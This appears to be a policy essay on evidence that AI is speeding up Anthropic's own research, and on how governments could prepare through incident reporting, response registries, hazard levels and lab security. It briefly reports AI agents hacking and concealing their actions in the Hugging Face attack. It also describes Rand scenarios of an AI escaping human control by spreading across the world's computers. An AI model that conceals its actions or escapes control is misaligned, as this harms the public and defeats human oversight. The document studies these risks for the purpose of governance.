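Recursive self-improvement may have begun before governments have agreed how to recognise it. From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed staff and saw internal test scores, including those of unreleased models. Rodriguez summarises METR's best guesses in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reporting that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI.

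Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People often overestimate such gains, but even if the estimate is accurate, the work as a whole might go only about twice as fast. This would happen if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged.

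The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores show a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

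A doubling also does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but considers a runaway explosion "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. METR found no bottleneck likely to take effect within 12 months, though it revised its view during the study and may have missed some bottlenecks. All these measurements cover well-specified tasks, which may have sped up more than the rest of the work.

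Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company reported a less than twofold speed-up. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it judged it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company had said in its safety document for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that this model had probably not met it.

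Arguably, one of the six events has already happened. It was disclosed in a share prospectus, and no federal agency had to do anything in response. Anthropic itself delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That would significantly constrain Anthropic, which finished training three internal models between July and October, often less than two months apart. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had no plan for keeping the officials in charge of such a rule honest, and that the big labs would end up writing it.

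Automated research has no victims and produces nothing to photograph. Anthropic was also selling shares, which gives sceptics a reason to distrust its claims of rapid progress. An official who fears China may conclude from the same numbers that America should develop AI faster. The evidence may also get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

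### A sudden loss of jobs

The evidence so far does not show sudden job losses. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but they did find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

The institutions that now handle AI are poorly suited to dealing with job losses. Mint reports that Jay Clayton's task is to plan for "SI-enabled threats", which does not obviously include job losses. The usual remedies, such as longer unemployment benefits and retraining, come from Congress and do not involve testing models. Economists would also argue for months over whether AI, interest rates or a recession was to blame. Mass unemployment might still do more than a cyberattack to build a majority for slowing AI down, because every member of Congress would have constituents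 who had lost work.

### Does Congress need another shock?

Wiblin argues that Congress probably won't pass a strong enough AI law over President Trump's veto until something at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack happens. He thinks labs need enforced time to test their models while those models are around human level, and that without it disaster is more likely than not. He accepts that Congress can immediately pass measures both parties already like, attach others to bills that Trump can hardly veto, question his nominees and make lab employees testify under oath. He thinks these steps are useful but will not slow the race enough. A stronger law would need many Republican votes to override a veto, and he does not expect those votes at the current level of concern.

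He is probably right about the votes. About four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if these slow development, but he ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the voter backlash in November. Since most voters already agree with him, a shock would have to make them care more about the issue.

The claim that a shock is necessary is weaker. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after a demonstration that had harmed nobody, and in November he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China after meeting Xi. Neither imposed binding rules on the labs, but both suggest that he can act without a disaster. Congress could also act without his support, as it did in 2020 when it overrode his veto of a defence bill. Whether these routes are enough depends on how much slowing is needed, which in turn depends on Wiblin's first and most disputed claim.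 Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could be satisfied with incident reports and a properly funded testing centre, measures that might pass without a shock.

A shock would not be enough either. The Hugging Face attack led to many bills but no law, and Congress did not fund most of the plan for the next pandemic even after Covid-19.

Waiting for a shock is also risky because angry legislators may write a bad law. Wiblin predicts that after a severe incident the public may want to punish AI companies, that most of the legislators involved will know little about the subject, and that people will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence". A law based on that slogan would have to define superintelligence, which Alex Sobel's bill in Britain did only by describing what such a system could do to the state. This risk makes a shock less welcome, and Wiblin sees it as a reason to draft good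 laws now.

People may also misread the event. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, and describes their hacking and concealment as learned tactics. It still considers AI a powerful tool that can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Its reading of the breach and Wiblin's could therefore support quite different laws. November's outages were harder still to interpret, because a cabinet secretary blamed AI before anyone had finished investigating.

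The most serious problem is that governments may respond too slowly. New laws took ten months to a year after Sputnik. If METR is right that the pace of AI progress has doubled, that period now brings as much progress as 20 to 24 months did before. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Many experts would put it far lower, but if he is even roughly right, a law passed in response to a shock in 2027 could arrive too late. A response would also come too late for the people killed by some of the possible warning shots on Wiblin's list, such as a pandemic caused by AI.

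### What governments could prepare

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology. It has five parts:

1. Before releasing a frontier system, a company writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat.
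2. Any event that weakens a claim in that case counts as an incident.
3. The company tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one.
4. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary, and can examine the system to find the cause.
5. It can then require every relevant company to make the same repair.

Suppose Anthropic's case for Fable 5 had claimed that the model's safeguards would stop users from obtaining working attack code. Amazon's finding in June would have weakened that claim, so Anthropic would have had a day to report it. Government testers could then have compared Fable 5 with other models and ordered a repair. The White House instead chose a worldwide shutdown.

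The number of incidents reported would depend on how companies wrote their cases. A company that made few precise claims would have few incidents to report, while one that made many could overwhelm the agency with reports of minor jailbreaks. Ortega's plan also covers only public systems, so it would have missed the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack. He notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use.

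Reporting an incident does not settle who does what next. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that labs, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies file plans in advance with a public registry. Each plan would state what would trigger action, the planned response and the resources set aside for it. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute jointly to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when participants did not know the threshold for disaster. The registry would at least let each organisation see what the others intended. Companies will probably resist, because a published plan limits their later choices and a badly chosen trigger could cause a damaging false alarm.

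In 2025, Rand researchers called for agreed ways to detect a loss of human control over an AI system, escalate it to the right officials and contain it. Another Rand study that year examined last resorts against an AI that had spread across the world's computers: destroying electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet, or releasing another AI to hunt the first. All three could fail or do enormous damage, which makes early detection much more valuable. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at Rand, says the time to prepare for self-improving AI is now, as reported in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

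*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy outline from November 2026, would give agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, like those the Energy Department uses for nuclear facilities. Examiners would work inside the labs, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories. The outline argues that "we can't wait until Americans are harmed to act". It has not yet become a bill, and the hard part is deciding which test results put a model at which level.

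Security at the labs requires the least agreement about AI's future, since people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree that China should not steal the models. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. Deciding whom to trust inside the labs is difficult. Humans First, an advocacy group, wants more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies, and the engineer arrested at OpenAI is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States. But a rule based on nationality would also put every other foreign researcher under suspicion, as happened in 1940 when Vannevar Bush kept foreign-born physicists off the uranium committee. Strict limits on who can copy a model's weights would apply to everyone,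 including American employees whom a foreign intelligence service had bribed or blackmailed.
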